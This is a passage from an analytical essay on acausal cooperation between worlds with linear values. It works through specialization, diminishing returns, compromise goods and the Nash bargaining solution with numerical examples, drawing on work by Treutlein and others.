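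Neither mistake lowers the weighted sum, because at a weight ratio of 0.8 every way of using a copy adds the same amount to it. This is an instance of Treutlein's result that mismatched choices stay on the frontier. But this efficiency does not compensate the side that falls below its default.

The damage comes from extreme choices. If people in every copy spend a share between 0.1 and 0.5 on A, even if they all choose different shares, the overall share is an average of these, so it also lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both sides are then at least as well off as by default. The mismatch in Treutlein's example did harm only because one player made the extreme choice of (2, −1).

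Treutlein also proves that the problem cannot arise if the set of possible outcomes is strictly convex, meaning its boundary has no straight stretches. If people in one world could reach the same total in two different ways, with other worlds making up the difference, mixtures of the two would form a straight line on the frontier. With linear values, the frontier consists entirely of straight stretches, so this result does not rule out the problem.

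Near-copies of a world weaken Treutlein's argument that parallel straight stretches are unlikely in practice, and the model he later develops weakens it further. In that model, each of a large number of players belongs to one of a few types, and players of the same type have the same values and options. If their values are linear, they have parallel faces by construction. So whether the problem arises depends on whether returns really are constant, not on how likely two slopes are to match.

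Treutlein's better answer is that one of the possible combinations may stand out as especially simple, as the even split does in his example. For copies of World 1, the obvious choice is for all of them to divide their resources the same way. People in the copies reason alike, so those in one copy who settle on 30 per cent can expect the others to do the same. This also fits Treutlein's later model, where he often assumes that all players of the same type follow the same strategy. Using the same division in every copy yields exactly (3, 9.6) if people can divide their resources finely enough.

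If they can't, people in each copy can draw lots and serve A with probability 0.3. The overall share then varies by chance, but less so when there are more copies.

| Number of copies | Standard deviation of the overall share | Chance that one side falls below its default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 percentage points | 100% |
| 10 | 14 percentage points | 7.6% |
| 100 | 4.6 percentage points | about 0.001% |

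With a hundred copies, A's total is typically within about half a unit of 3, and B's is even closer to 9.6.

Lotteries work less well when the exact number of volunteers matters. Oesterheld describes a game in which twenty people each decide whether to send in their names. If exactly five do, those five win a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Without communicating, they do best if each sends in their name with a probability of one quarter, but then exactly five do so only about 20 per cent of the time. The exact number matters little in our case, because having 29 or 31 copies serve A is almost as good as having 30.

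The lotteries must be independent, though. Treutlein expects ordinary randomizing to be independent, because agents in different universes have no shared device to consult. But people in near-copies of one civilization might easily choose the same "random" procedure. If they all look up the same digit of π, they all get the same answer, and the outcome is (10, 4) or (0, 12). They need a physical source of chance that can turn out differently in each copy.

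In a variant of Oesterheld's game, each participant finds a number from 1 to 20 on the back of the letter. If they all decide beforehand that numbers 1 to 5 should reply, they are certain to win. Small differences between near-copies could divide the work in the same way. If their critical ratios are spread evenly between 0.799 and 0.801, the 30 per cent with the lowest ratios should serve A, and a weight ratio of 0.7996 would achieve this. But people would have to know that weight ratio, and their own productivities, to within a small fraction of 1 per cent. If they ignore the differences and each spend 30 per cent on A, they lose only about 0.002 units of B.

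## How nearly linear values must be

Constant returns are an idealization. People usually take the easiest opportunities first, so the last unit of resources they spend on a value tends to achieve less than the first. How much this weakens the case for specialization depends on how fast returns diminish compared with how much the worlds differ. It also matters whether returns diminish within each world or only on the total across all worlds.

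### Diminishing returns within each world

Suppose that spending x units of resources on A in some world yields

a x^(1−η) / (1−η)

where η (the Greek letter eta) measures how fast returns diminish. Spending y units on B yields the same expression with b and y in place of a and x. If η is 0, returns are constant. If η is 0.5, the yield is proportional to the square root of the resources, and as η approaches 1 the yield comes to behave like a logarithm. Dividing by 1−η keeps the next step simple: when A already has x units, a little more adds a x^(−η) per unit.

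To maximize the shared sum, people should move resources between the values until a further unit adds the same amount either way:

λ_A a x^(−η) = λ_B b y^(−η).

Rearranging gives the odds of spending on A rather than B:

x/y = (λ_A a / λ_B b)^(1/η).

The bracket contains the ratio of the two values' scores. With constant returns, the value with the higher score gets all of a world's resources, however small its lead. With diminishing returns, it gets only a larger share, and the exponent 1/η determines how much larger. Suppose the scores are equal, so that people split their resources evenly, and A's weight then rises by 5 per cent. If η is 0.05, the ratio of A's resources to the other value's becomes 1.05^20, or about 2.65 to 1, and A's share rises to 73 per cent.

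| η | Drop in the yield of a further unit when spending doubles | A's share after the 5% rise | Score ratio at which A gets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 99.2% | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 73% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 52.4% | 3 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 51.2% | 9 |

The corner allocation is the limit as η goes to 0. People who specialize completely when η is small but positive lose very little. With two values, the loss is largest when the scores are equal, where it is 3.4 per cent of the world's best possible contribution at η = 0.05 and 29 per cent at η = 0.5.

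The last column shows why no single η counts as "nearly linear". In the swap example with equal weights, the better score in each world is three times the other, so at η = 0.05 people should spend practically everything on one value. Even square-root returns put 90 per cent of each world into the value it serves better. But if people can produce 10 for one value or 10.5 for the other, square-root returns lead to a split of about 48 to 52.

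We can apply this to the earlier bell curve of critical ratios, with the weight ratio at the median. If the logarithms of the critical ratios have a standard deviation of 1, 91 per cent of worlds spend at least 90 per cent of their resources on one value at η = 0.05. This share falls to 27 per cent at η = 0.5 and 3 per cent at η = 1. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the share is 3 per cent even at η = 0.05. Worlds specialize almost completely when η is small compared with the spread of their critical ratios. Near-copies of one civilization would have very similar critical ratios, so they would need returns extremely close to constant to specialize this much.

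In the two-world example, suppose that output equals productivity times the square root of the resources spent. World 1 still yields 10 for A or 8 for B if it spends everything on one value, and World 2 still yields 1 or 4. With equal weights, A now gets 61 per cent of World 1's resources and 6 per cent of World 2's, for totals of about (8.05, 8.88). If B's holders live in World 1, both sides do better than the default of (1, 8), whereas B's holders would have refused the corner at (10, 4). Any weight ratio between about 0.08 and 1.3 benefits both sides. Part of this improvement comes from how I scaled the example, since half a world's resources now achieve 71 per cent of what all of them would.

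Even much weaker curvature allows the weights to lead people to a point that they could not lead them to under exactly linear values. At η = 0.05, a weight ratio of about 0.767 leads the people of World 1 to spend 30 per cent of their resources on A. If World 1 consists of a hundred copies, people in every copy will choose the same division without coordinating. They still need fairly accurate weights, because raising the ratio by 1 per cent raises A's share to 34 per cent.

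The two values can also differ in curvature. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice's value is linear and Bob's has square-root returns. Alice controls 10 units of resources and Bob controls 5. In the compromise that Treutlein calculates, each of them spends about 1.85 units on Bob's value and the rest on Alice's. The amounts are equal because a further unit always adds the same to Alice's value, so both stop funding Bob's value at the same point. With these weights, someone with a thousand units would still spend only about 1.85 on Bob's value. In a large enough world, a linear value therefore gets nearly all the resources if its only competitors have diminishing returns.

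Finally, a world can behave as if it had diminishing returns even if each of its parts has constant returns. *Universes can specialize* points out that different parts of a universe may suit different goods. Its people would then sort the parts by critical ratio, as we sorted the worlds, and a small change in the weights would switch only a few parts to a different good.

### Diminishing returns on the total

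Some people may value each additional painting less as the number of paintings across all worlds grows. For them, returns diminish on that total, even if painters in each world can produce the thousandth painting as easily as the first.

Diminishing returns in the total across all worlds preserve specialization. Suppose the utility for each value is the square root of its total, T_A or T_B. A little more of A then adds λ_A/(2√T_A) per unit to the shared sum, whichever world it comes from. People in every world therefore face the same trade-off between A and B, and each world still goes entirely to one value unless its critical ratio exactly matches that trade-off.

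In the two-world example with equal weights, World 2 still spends all its resources on B, and World 1 spends 83 per cent of its resources on A. The totals are about (8.33, 5.33). At these totals, a further unit of A adds 0.8 times as much to the sum as a further unit of B, and 0.8 is World 1's critical ratio. Only World 1 divides its resources here, whereas both worlds did when returns diminished within each world. Even with a million worlds, at most one would divide its resources between two values, provided that the worlds' critical ratios all differed.

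The jumps also disappear. If A's weight rises by 5 per cent, its share of World 1 rises from 83 to 87 per cent, because each extra unit of A makes the next one less valuable. B's holders would still refuse the equal-weights outcome if they lived in World 1, since they would get 5.33 instead of 8. But any weight ratio between about 0.24 and 0.63 produces a division that benefits both sides.

As with average welfare, the drawback is that people need to know what happens in other worlds. World 1's people can work out that they should spend 83 per cent on A only if they know that World 2 supplies 4 units of B. If they ignored World 2, they would spend 56 per cent on A. With many worlds, nobody's contribution noticeably changes the totals, so people have to rely on estimates, and an error in the estimates works like an error in the weights. If the inhabitants of a hundred near-copies all conclude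 that A is scarce, they may all switch to A and make B scarce instead.

### Doubts about the other side

In the linear swap example, all gains vanish once each side believes fewer than a quarter of the other agents hold the other value. Treutlein works out how gains shrink in two models with diminishing returns. The worlds in these models are alike, so the gains come entirely from diversification.

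In the square-root model, q is again the share of agents who a party believes hold the other value, and both sides have the same q. If everyone spends a share s of their resources on the value they do not hold, each party expects its own value to receive an amount proportional to

(1 − q)√(1 − s) + q√s.

The first term comes from agents who share the value, and the second from those who do not. The sum is largest when s/(1 − s) = (q/(1 − q))². This is the curvature formula with η = 0.5, with beliefs in place of weights and productivities. If q is 0.5, everyone divides their resources equally. If q is 0.1, each agent spends only 1.2 per cent on the other value.

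Treutlein's other model has logarithmic returns, and r is the amount of resources each agent controls. Logarithmic returns make the exponent in the curvature formula 1, so agents who put q at 0.1 still spend 10 per cent on the other value. The table shows the gains in this model and in the linear swap example as percentages of what each side expects by default.

| Believed share q | Linear, swap example | Square root, identical worlds | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 1 billion |
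|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The rapid fall in the square-root column is the "double decrease" described by Stuart Armstrong, whose result Treutlein reproduces. As a simple example, suppose that each side must give up x²/2 units of its own value to help the other by x units, so each further unit of help requires a larger sacrifice than the last. If both sides put the chance that the other exists at q, each should help until a further unit would require giving up q, which means providing q units of help and losing q²/2. Each side then expects to receive q units with probability q, for a net gain of q² − q²/2 = q²/2. When q halves, help is half as likely to arrive and there is half as much of it, so the gain falls to a quarter.

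Gains shrink even faster as q falls when values are closer to linear. With identical worlds and a low q, gains are roughly proportional to (q/(1 − q))^(1/η), so at η = 0.25 they fall with the fourth power of q/(1 − q). Worlds have more to gain if they also differ. In the swap example with square-root returns, each side still gains about 5 per cent at q = 0.1, whereas neither side gains anything with linear values.

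Some trade survives because people who have been optimizing only for their own value can shift very slightly towards another value while giving up almost none of their own, provided their options form a smooth curve. Treutlein takes this idea, called "marginal charity", from the economist Robin Hanson. With linear values, by contrast, the first unit of help sacrifices as much as the last. Treutlein adds that even with a curved frontier, the gains from trade are very small if the frontier bends so sharply that the efficient outcomes lie close to the default.

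Disagreement about how common each set of values is reduces the gains from bargaining more than rarity does. Suppose everyone agrees that three-quarters of agents hold values A and one-quarter hold values B. In Treutlein's model with square-root returns, the bargaining rule he uses raises A's utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and B's from 0.25 to about 0.39. But if each side believes that three-quarters of agents share its own values, both gain only about 5 per cent.

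Treutlein calls the logarithmic case "Paretotopia", after an idea of Eric Drexler's. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) is about parties on Earth who expect advanced AI to multiply their resources. Suppose two parties each hold half of all resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up much poorer. But if the total grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10 per cent still has 200 times what it started with. In natural logarithms, that is a gain of 5.3, compared with 6.9 for half of the new total and 7.5 for 90 per cent. Drexler concludes that fighting for the larger share isn't worth the risk.

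A later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges a weakness of the logarithmic model. The model implies that, whatever someone's current income, doubling $100,000 a year is worth as much as doubling $100 million. Most people who make $100,000 would care far more about the first doubling, which suggests that their returns diminish faster than the model assumes.

This reassurance does not apply to linear values. A party that wants as many happy lives as possible gains 80 per cent more from 900 units of resources than from 500, however rich it already is. Its returns would be logarithmic only if happy lives became steadily harder to produce as its resources grew. That may be true of the best opportunities on one planet, but it seems less likely for a civilization that can repeat the same project in many galaxies.

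### Goods that serve several values

So far, every unit of resources has served one value, but people can often make things that more than one party wants. *Acausal trade: different utilities, different trades*, a post in the same series by Armstrong as *Double decrease*, describes a nearly ideal trade in which one agent likes staples, another likes green objects, and both decide to make green staples.

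We can add such a good to the two-world example. Suppose the people of World 1 can also make something that yields 7 for A and 6 for B per unit of resources. Its score is 7λ_A + 6λ_B, which is higher than 10λ_A if the weight ratio λ_A/λ_B is below 2, and higher than 8λ_B if the ratio is above 2/7, or about 0.286. They should therefore make the joint good whenever the ratio is between these limits. The people of World 2 still produce for B, so the outcome is (7, 10), which is better for both sides than the default of (1, 8).

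World 1 still specializes completely, but in one good rather than one value. Linearity implies only that people should spend everything on whatever has the highest score per unit. This leads to one value per world only if each good serves one value.

A joint good belongs on the frontier if it does better than dividing the resources. The good in World 1 achieves 70 per cent of what the world could do for A and 75 per cent of what it could do for B, for a total of 145 per cent, whereas dividing the resources always gives exactly 100. Green staples would come close to 200, and so would making two separate goods that use different inputs, a possibility Stein-Perlman mentions. If A needs mostly energy and B mostly matter, people may be able to serve both almost fully.

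Joint goods also make the jumps smaller. Without one, lowering the weight ratio below 0.8 moves the outcome from (10, 4) to (0, 12). With it, the outcome moves from (10, 4) to (7, 10) at a ratio of 2, and to (0, 12) only at 0.286. If people could choose from a range of goods, some slightly better for A and others for B, the frontier could become a smooth curve. For a suitable range, it would be the same curve that square-root returns produce, even though returns to each good are constant.

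In *Universes can specialize*, Stein-Perlman notes that discussions of acausal cooperation usually focus on compromise goods, but he expects specialization between universes to matter more. He says many preferences are flexible. For example, someone who dislikes suffering and wants all sentient beings to have somewhat happy, meaningful lives can accept many kinds of world. Other preferences, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness, look rigid. He suspects there is little room for compromise goods between rigid preferences, though he says others have the opposite intuition.

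Emery Cooper expects compromise goods to matter a great deal because many values concern groups of complex minds. Such values are partly compatible, and they require some of the same resources, since several parties need the minds.

The swap example shows how strong the overlap must be. Suppose people in each world can make a joint good that achieves a share s of what their world could do for each value. In World 1 it yields s for A and 3s for B. With equal weights, its score is 4s, compared with 3 for serving B alone, so people should make it if s is above 75 per cent. If s is 90 per cent, each value receives 3.6 in total instead of 3. The threshold would rise to about 99 per cent if each world were a hundred times better at serving the other side's value than its own, and fall to 50 per cent if the worlds were identical.

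Cooper and Stein-Perlman could therefore both be right about different groups of cooperators. Joint goods are most promising among similar civilizations, while specialization is most promising among universes with very different physics.

The overlap may shrink as technology improves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that people with very different moral views agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these are useful for many purposes. It argues that this agreement will probably break down as people become able to optimize for more specific goals. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might resemble undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful preferences, which someone who values satisfied preferences would consider a poor life. In our example, if the people of World 1 learned to produce 100 for A or 80 for B, while the joint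 good still yielded 7 and 6, they would stop making the joint good. The overlap in requirements that Cooper describes might persist if both sides still needed complex minds, but not if pure bliss turned out to require much simpler ones.

Joint goods are also safer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk article, "convergent priorities", which several value systems share, are less risky than comparative advantages. Someone who follows her comparative advantage may do work that is neutral or even harmful by her own values, and she then depends entirely on others to reciprocate. In the two-world example, suppose the people of World 1 help A's holders, but A's holders keep World 2 for themselves. B would get nothing if World 1 had switched to A completely, but would still get 6 of its default 8 if World 1 had made the joint good.

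The article still expects comparative advantages to allow particularly large gains. It also warns that a cautious focus on shared priorities is bad for parties whose values overlap little with anyone else's. It envisions values clustering around different shared priorities, where some values belong to several clusters and others can be helped only by people who happen to be unusually well placed to do so.

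### Values that are cheap to satisfy

Stein-Perlman assumes linearity only "beyond some low threshold", so each value could still receive a little almost everywhere. Suppose that the first hundredth of a world's resources that people devote to a value yields ten times as much per unit as the rest. In the two-world example with equal weights, complete specialization would give A 10.9 and B 4.36. If people in each world instead reserve 1 per cent for the value they mostly neglect, A still receives 10.9, and B receives 5.12. Specialization would still be almost complete, but the small shares would provide about a sixth of everything B received.

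The Center on Long-Term Risk article relies on the same pattern when it suggests that people regularly spend an hour thinking about how to benefit a randomly selected value system. In the first hour, they may find an opportunity that takes few resources and that nobody had looked for. Similarly, Cooper thinks that variety within each universe, which some value systems may favor, might take relatively few resources to provide.

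The extreme case is someone who wants a monument in as many worlds as possible. Suppose that their value, D, gains 1 for each world that has one, and that building it takes a thousandth of the world's resources. D is additive across worlds, and the millionth world adds as much as the first, but a second monument in the same world adds nothing. In World 1, which is devoted to A, building a monument reduces A by 0.01 units, so people should build it if D's weight is more than a hundredth of A's. In World 2, it reduces B by 0.004 units. If all three weights are equal, D gets the most it can from both worlds, while the totals for A and B fall only from (10, 4) to (9.99, 3.996).

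D's holders also have a lot to offer in return. If they live in a third world, they have no use for the resources left after building their own monument, so they can devote 99.9 per cent of that world to A or B with no loss to D. D would have one monument by default, but has three with cooperation. Easily satisfied values can therefore increase the resources that go to linear values, even though they violate the assumption of linearity.

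This works only if such demands are few or compatible. A hundred different monuments would take up a tenth of every world, and a thousand would leave nothing for A or B. People would then have to rank the monuments by weight per unit of resources used and build the highest-ranked first. A slight change in a monument's weight could decide whether it appeared in every similar world or in none.

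## Bargaining rules that specialize without jumping

When B's holders live in World 1 of the two-world example, both sides gain if people there spend between 10 and 50 per cent of their resources on A. No choice of weights singles out a division in this range, so the parties need some other way to choose one. Equilibrium theory does not settle the choice either. Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to the default can be an equilibrium among agents who treat their own choices as evidence of what others will do. Spending 20 per cent on A would work if everyone expected it, and so would spending 40 per cent.

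### Maximizing the product of the gains

The best-known rule for such cases is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the default, it selects the one with the highest product of gains:

(U_A − d_A)(U_B − d_B)

where d_A and d_B are the default totals, here 1 and 8. If a share s of World 1 goes to A, the totals are (10s, 12 − 8s), as before, and the product is (10s − 1)(4 − 8s). This is zero at shares of 0.1 and 0.5, where one side gains nothing, and highest halfway between them, at 0.3. The outcome is (3, 9.6), with gains of 2 for A and 1.6 for B.

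Multiplying all of A's numbers by a hundred multiplies every product by a hundred, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The parties don't have to rescale their utility functions first, the step where the formulas for choosing weights failed.

Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. In the example, if A's gains are measured in units of 2 and B's in units of 1.6, the outcomes on the frontier that both sides would accept form a straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). This line is symmetrical, so a rule that wastes nothing and treats the parties alike must choose its midpoint, (1, 1), which is (3, 9.6) in the original units. For less regular cases, Nash added the condition that removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome. Treutlein also likes an alternative condition from Lensberg (1988), which says that if some parties keep their agreed payoffs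 and the rest renegotiate what remains, they should arrive at the same result.

Models of haggling support the same conclusion. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, two parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is some chance that talks collapse and both get the default. If that chance is 10 per cent, the party who makes the first offer gets 52.6 per cent of a surplus that they can transfer between them at a constant rate. At 1 per cent she gets 50.25 per cent, and as the chance approaches zero, her share approaches the even split that Nash's rule selects.

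The main alternative to Nash's rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the largest gain it could have. If we count only outcomes that both sides would accept, the largest gains are 4 and 3.2, and the solution is also (3, 9.6). If we count all outcomes, as Treutlein's definition does, the largest gains are 10 and 4, and World 1's share for A rises to 0.37. Treutlein prefers Nash's rule partly because people who cannot communicate need a rule that others will also think of. He found more than ten times as many papers on Google Scholar about Nash's rule as about Kalai–Smorodinsky, though he acknowledges that Nash's fame and head start may explain some of the difference.

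### Gains over what?

Some versions of the rule multiply the totals themselves, which amounts to a default of zero. In the two-world example, the product is then 10s(12 − 8s), which is highest at a share of 0.75 and gives the outcome (7.5, 6). The product rule only keeps people from falling below its baseline, which here is zero. B's holders would refuse this outcome because they could have had 8 on their own.

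Raising B's baseline by one unit raises B's final total by half a unit and lowers A's by 0.625, so each side has a stake in how the parties define the default. Treutlein discusses an alternative called the threat point, where each side picks its fallback action to improve its bargaining position. This changes nothing in our examples, because each side already gives the other nothing by default, and producing less of its own value would only weaken its position. It could matter if people could actively harm a value, for instance by creating suffering. Treutlein shows that bargaining from the threat point can leave someone worse off than at the ordinary default. He thinks coercion should be irrelevant where nobody can make an explicit threat, but does not consider the matter settled.

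### Weights that depend on the gains

Maximizing the product of the gains also maximizes the sum of their logarithms. A small increase in A raises this sum by 1/(U_A − d_A) per unit, so the rule behaves like a weighted sum in which each value's weight is one divided by its gain. At (3, 9.6) the weights are 1/2 for A and 1/1.6 for B. Their ratio is 0.8, which is the critical ratio of World 1. World 2's critical ratio is higher, at 4, so World 2 should serve B.

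The solution maximizes this weighted sum over all possible outcomes, including distant ones. If some outcome had a higher sum, moving slightly towards it would increase the product. Worlds therefore still specialize, and the limit of n − 1 extra assignments still applies. In the swap example, both sides gain 2 at (3, 3), so the weight ratio is 1. This lies between the critical ratios of 1/3 and 3, so neither world divides its resources.

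The weights change if one side gets too much. If World 1's share for A rose to 0.4, the gains would be 3 and 0.8, the weight ratio would fall to 0.27, and the people of World 1 should move resources back to B. At a share of 0.2, the ratio would be 2.4 and they should move resources towards A. This resembles diminishing returns on each value's total, but it comes from the rule rather than from what anyone wants.

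With many varied worlds, the rule mostly serves to choose the weights. In the earlier example, the critical ratios follow a bell curve with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for their logarithms, and productivities multiply to 1. If A's holders instead live in 80 per cent of the worlds, equal weights would leave A about 14 per cent below its default, because half of the worlds would serve B. The Nash solution corresponds to a weight ratio of about 2.1, at which 77 per cent of the worlds serve A. A then ends up 12 per cent above its default, and B ends up at double its default. The people in each world can compare their own critical ratio with 2.1.

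### The same calculation as a market

Economists have long used this calculation to find market prices. In a linear Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods. They have no other use for their money, and each spends it on the goods that give her the most utility per unit of money. At equilibrium prices, the buyers spend their whole budgets and every good sells out.

*Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) traces the connection to a program that Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959. The program maximizes the geometric average of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. With two buyers, A and B, the average is U_A^α × U_B^(1−α), where α is A's share of the total budget. *Matching Markets* (2021) states the theorem that the program's solutions are exactly the market's equilibria. The equilibrium prices and utilities are unique, although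 several allocations may produce them.

Here the goods are worlds, and each value has a buyer. If the buyers for A and B each have a budget of 1 in the two-world example, World 1 costs 4/3 and World 2 costs 2/3. A's buyer spends her whole budget on three-quarters of World 1, where each unit of money yields 7.5 units of A. B's buyer gets 6 units of B per unit of money in either world. She spends 2/3 on World 2 and 1/3 on the remaining quarter of World 1. The totals are (7.5, 6), the same as under the product rule with a baseline of zero.

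A world's price is its highest score when each buyer's weight is her budget divided by her utility. For World 1, A's score is 10/7.5 and B's is 8/6, both equal to 4/3. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) explains that these prices are the program's Lagrange variables, which measure how much a little more of each good would improve the objective.

Giving both sides equal budgets treats the worlds as common property. If each side's budget were instead the market value of its own world, B's holders would have twice as much money as A's, and the totals would be (5, 8). Neither side would do worse than the default, but A's holders would get the entire gain. The Nash solution with the default as its baseline divides the gain between the two sides.

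### Totals, not separate worlds

People must apply the product rule to the totals across all worlds. Suppose instead that, in the swap example, people in each world maximize the product of what their own world produces for A and B. If people in World 1 spend a share x on A, they produce x for A and 3(1 − x) for B, and the product is highest at x = 1/2. The same holds in World 2, so the totals are (2, 2) rather than (3, 3).

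The loss occurs because the productivities don't affect the split. The product of ax and b(1 − x) is ab times x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2 whatever a and b are. A rule that doesn't depend on scale within each world therefore can't take account of comparative advantage between worlds.

Using the default as the baseline makes the local version even worse. By default, the people of World 1 already produce as much A as they can, so any help for B lowers A's local total. No choice in World 1 or World 2 benefits both values, so everyone would stay at (1, 1).

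Totals across worlds are right only for values that people hold across worlds. Many people also want things for their own world, such as a comfortable life for its inhabitants, and comfort elsewhere does not compensate them. Suppose a unit of resources yields 1 for A in one world and 3 in another, and each world's inhabitants also want to spend resources locally. The baseline is zero and A has an exponent of 1/2. If we treat all local spending as a single value with an exponent of 1/2, the more productive world spends everything on A and its inhabitants get nothing locally. If we treat each population's local wants as a separate value with an exponent of 1/4, that world spends two-thirds on A and a third locally. The less productive world spends nothing on A in either case.

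### Which changes remain smooth

Treutlein cites Lensberg's result that the Nash solution is continuous in both the default and the set of possible outcomes. Small mistakes about either therefore change the totals only slightly.

The same is true of the exponents in the weighted version, (U_A − d_A)^α × (U_B − d_B)^(1−α), as long as both are positive. Then only one pair of totals can be best, because if two pairs tied, a mixture of them would have a higher product. Since each α has a single best pair, the chosen totals do not jump as α changes.

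| Exponent α for A | Totals with a baseline of zero | Totals with a baseline of (1, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (3.75, 9) | (2, 10.4) |
| 0.5 | (7.5, 6) | (3, 9.6) |
| 0.75 | (10, 4) | (4, 8.8) |
| 0.95 | (10.45, 2.2) | (4.8, 8.16) |

With the default as the baseline, every α between 0 and 1 benefits both sides. The parties can disagree about who deserves more and still all prefer the agreement to none. If the exponents start equal, raising the ratio of A's to B's by 5 per cent increases World 1's share for A only from 30 to 30.5 per cent. On the $100 split, the rule divides the money in proportion to the exponents.

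In the first column of totals, the outcome moves steadily along the first flat face as α rises, reaches the corner (10, 4) at 0.67, stays there until 0.91 and then moves along the second face. Under a weighted sum, the outcome also stays at the corners, but it jumps across the faces between them.

Individual worlds can still switch abruptly. In a linear Fisher market, equilibrium prices respond continuously to budgets and utilities. But Megiddo and Vazirani (2007), in *Continuity Properties of Equilibrium Prices and Allocations in Linear Fisher Markets*, found that some equilibrium allocations may have no close counterpart after a small change in the utilities.

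Suppose two worlds each yield 1 for A or 1 for B, and the baseline is zero. The rule requires totals of (1, 1), but either world could serve A while the other serves B, or both could divide their resources between the two values. If the first world becomes 1 per cent better at producing A, it must serve A and the second must serve B. If it instead becomes 1 per cent better at producing B, the worlds swap roles. The totals barely change, so the parties have no reason to care which world serves them. But people in the two worlds must agree on which has the advantage, or both worlds might serve the same value.

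Continuity fails when exponents reach zero. Suppose Alice can receive up to $100, and another $100 is available only to Bob and Carol. The rule divides the second $100 in proportion to Bob's and Carol's exponents. Bob gets $25 if these are 0.01 and 0.03, and also if they are 0.0001 and 0.0003. Swapping the exponents gives him $75 in both cases. When both exponents are zero, the product depends only on what Alice gets, so every division of the second $100 is equally good. No single division can be the limit of both the $25 and the $75 cases.

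The remedy is to give everyone at least a small positive exponent. This can help a minor party a lot if the major parties have little use for some resources. In the example, Bob and Carol always divide $100 between them, however small their exponents are.

### Preferring a lottery to both prizes

If the people of World 1 cannot divide their resources, the rule requires them to serve A with probability 0.3, and it ranks this lottery above either of its outcomes. Cole (2016) notes in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* that, in the most natural formulation, keeping goods whole can reduce the achievable product by an arbitrarily large factor. Here, no whole-world allocation benefits both sides without a lottery.

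Someone who maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes. The rule sometimes does, so it violates the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two options not reverse when the same third prospect is mixed into both with the same probability. The rule respects unanimity, but Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to it because the theorem also assumes that the compromise itself obeys expected utility theory.

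Critics worry that such violations make people exploitable. Suppose a couple must choose a city to live in and use the product of their utilities to decide. Atlanta gives Alice 5 and Bob 1, while Boston gives Alice 2 and Bob 4, so they prefer Boston by 8 to 5. Now suppose Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, where Alice would get 2 and Bob 10. They must choose a fallback in case he doesn't get it. Atlanta gives Alice and Bob expected utilities of 2.6 and 8.2, for a product of 21.3. Boston gives them 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They choose Atlanta, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants most. If the job then falls through and they decide afresh, they will prefer Boston again and might pay a fee to switch.

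One reply is that they should stick to their plan, so that nobody can charge them for changing it. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this general position, arguing that giving up the axiom makes people neither irrational nor exploitable. It connects the idea with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best in advance even after learning more. Treutlein assumes that agents commit once and for all, so nobody can later sell them a change of plan.

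Another reply is that the parties can keep expected utility by tossing a suitable coin and maximizing whichever weighted sum it selects. In the two-world example, they could adopt a weight ratio of 0.9 with probability 0.3 and a ratio of 0.7 otherwise. The people of World 2 serve B at both ratios, so only the people of World 1 need to see the result. The parties don't need a coin where the frontier is curved or at a corner.

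I find this reply convincing about what people in each world should do, but it doesn't explain the choice of coin. At a weight ratio of 0.8, a weighted sum ranks every probability equally, so the parties still need something like the product of the gains to arrive at 0.3. They also still need to commit to the result of the toss, because if the people of World 1 are assigned to serve A, they would do better by their own value to toss again.

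### Scale and side payments

The product rule's division does not depend on how much is at stake for each side in absolute terms. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob split 100 tokens. Alice can exchange a token for a cent, and Bob can exchange one for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the rule gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gives up $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and the rule gives each of them $500 million.

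A reader objected that this division gives Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. The post's author replied that the surplus exists only if both agree, so they have equal claims to it, though Bob should first recover any costs of obtaining his better rate. Another reader doubted that anyone can compare utilities between people. The author replied that we can at least compare what people would pay, for example by holding an auction in which bidding honestly is the best strategy.

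People in separate worlds cannot send each other money, but one side can compensate the other with production in another world. Suppose two parties divide two worlds, with a baseline of zero. The first world yields 1 for A or 1,000 for B, and the second yields 1 for either. If they apply the product rule to each world separately, they split both evenly, for totals of (1, 500.5). If they apply it to the totals, the first world produces for B and the second for A, for (1, 1,000). B's side gets all of the first world and compensates A's side by giving up its half of the second.

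The two-world example already contains such payments. A's holders give up 1 unit of A in World 2 to provide 4 units of B. In return, B's holders give up 2.4 units of B in World 1 to provide 3 units of A. World 1 sets the exchange rate, because its people can always turn 10 units of A into 8 of B. At this rate, A's net gain of 2 units is worth 1.6 units of B, which equals B's net gain. As the post points out, whenever the parties can make payments at a constant rate, and the payments can be large enough to cover any move they might want, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's maximize the surplus and split it equally.

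This doesn't show that two units of A matter as much as 1.6 units of B. If World 1 could produce 100 units of A, the exchange rate would change, but a unit of A would be just as valuable to the people who want it.

### Who counts as a party

An equal split depends on how many parties there are. In Treutlein's example, three players must divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have the same utility function. Nash's rule gives two-thirds to the shared goal and one-third to the third player's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half, which Treutlein considers unfair to the two who agree.

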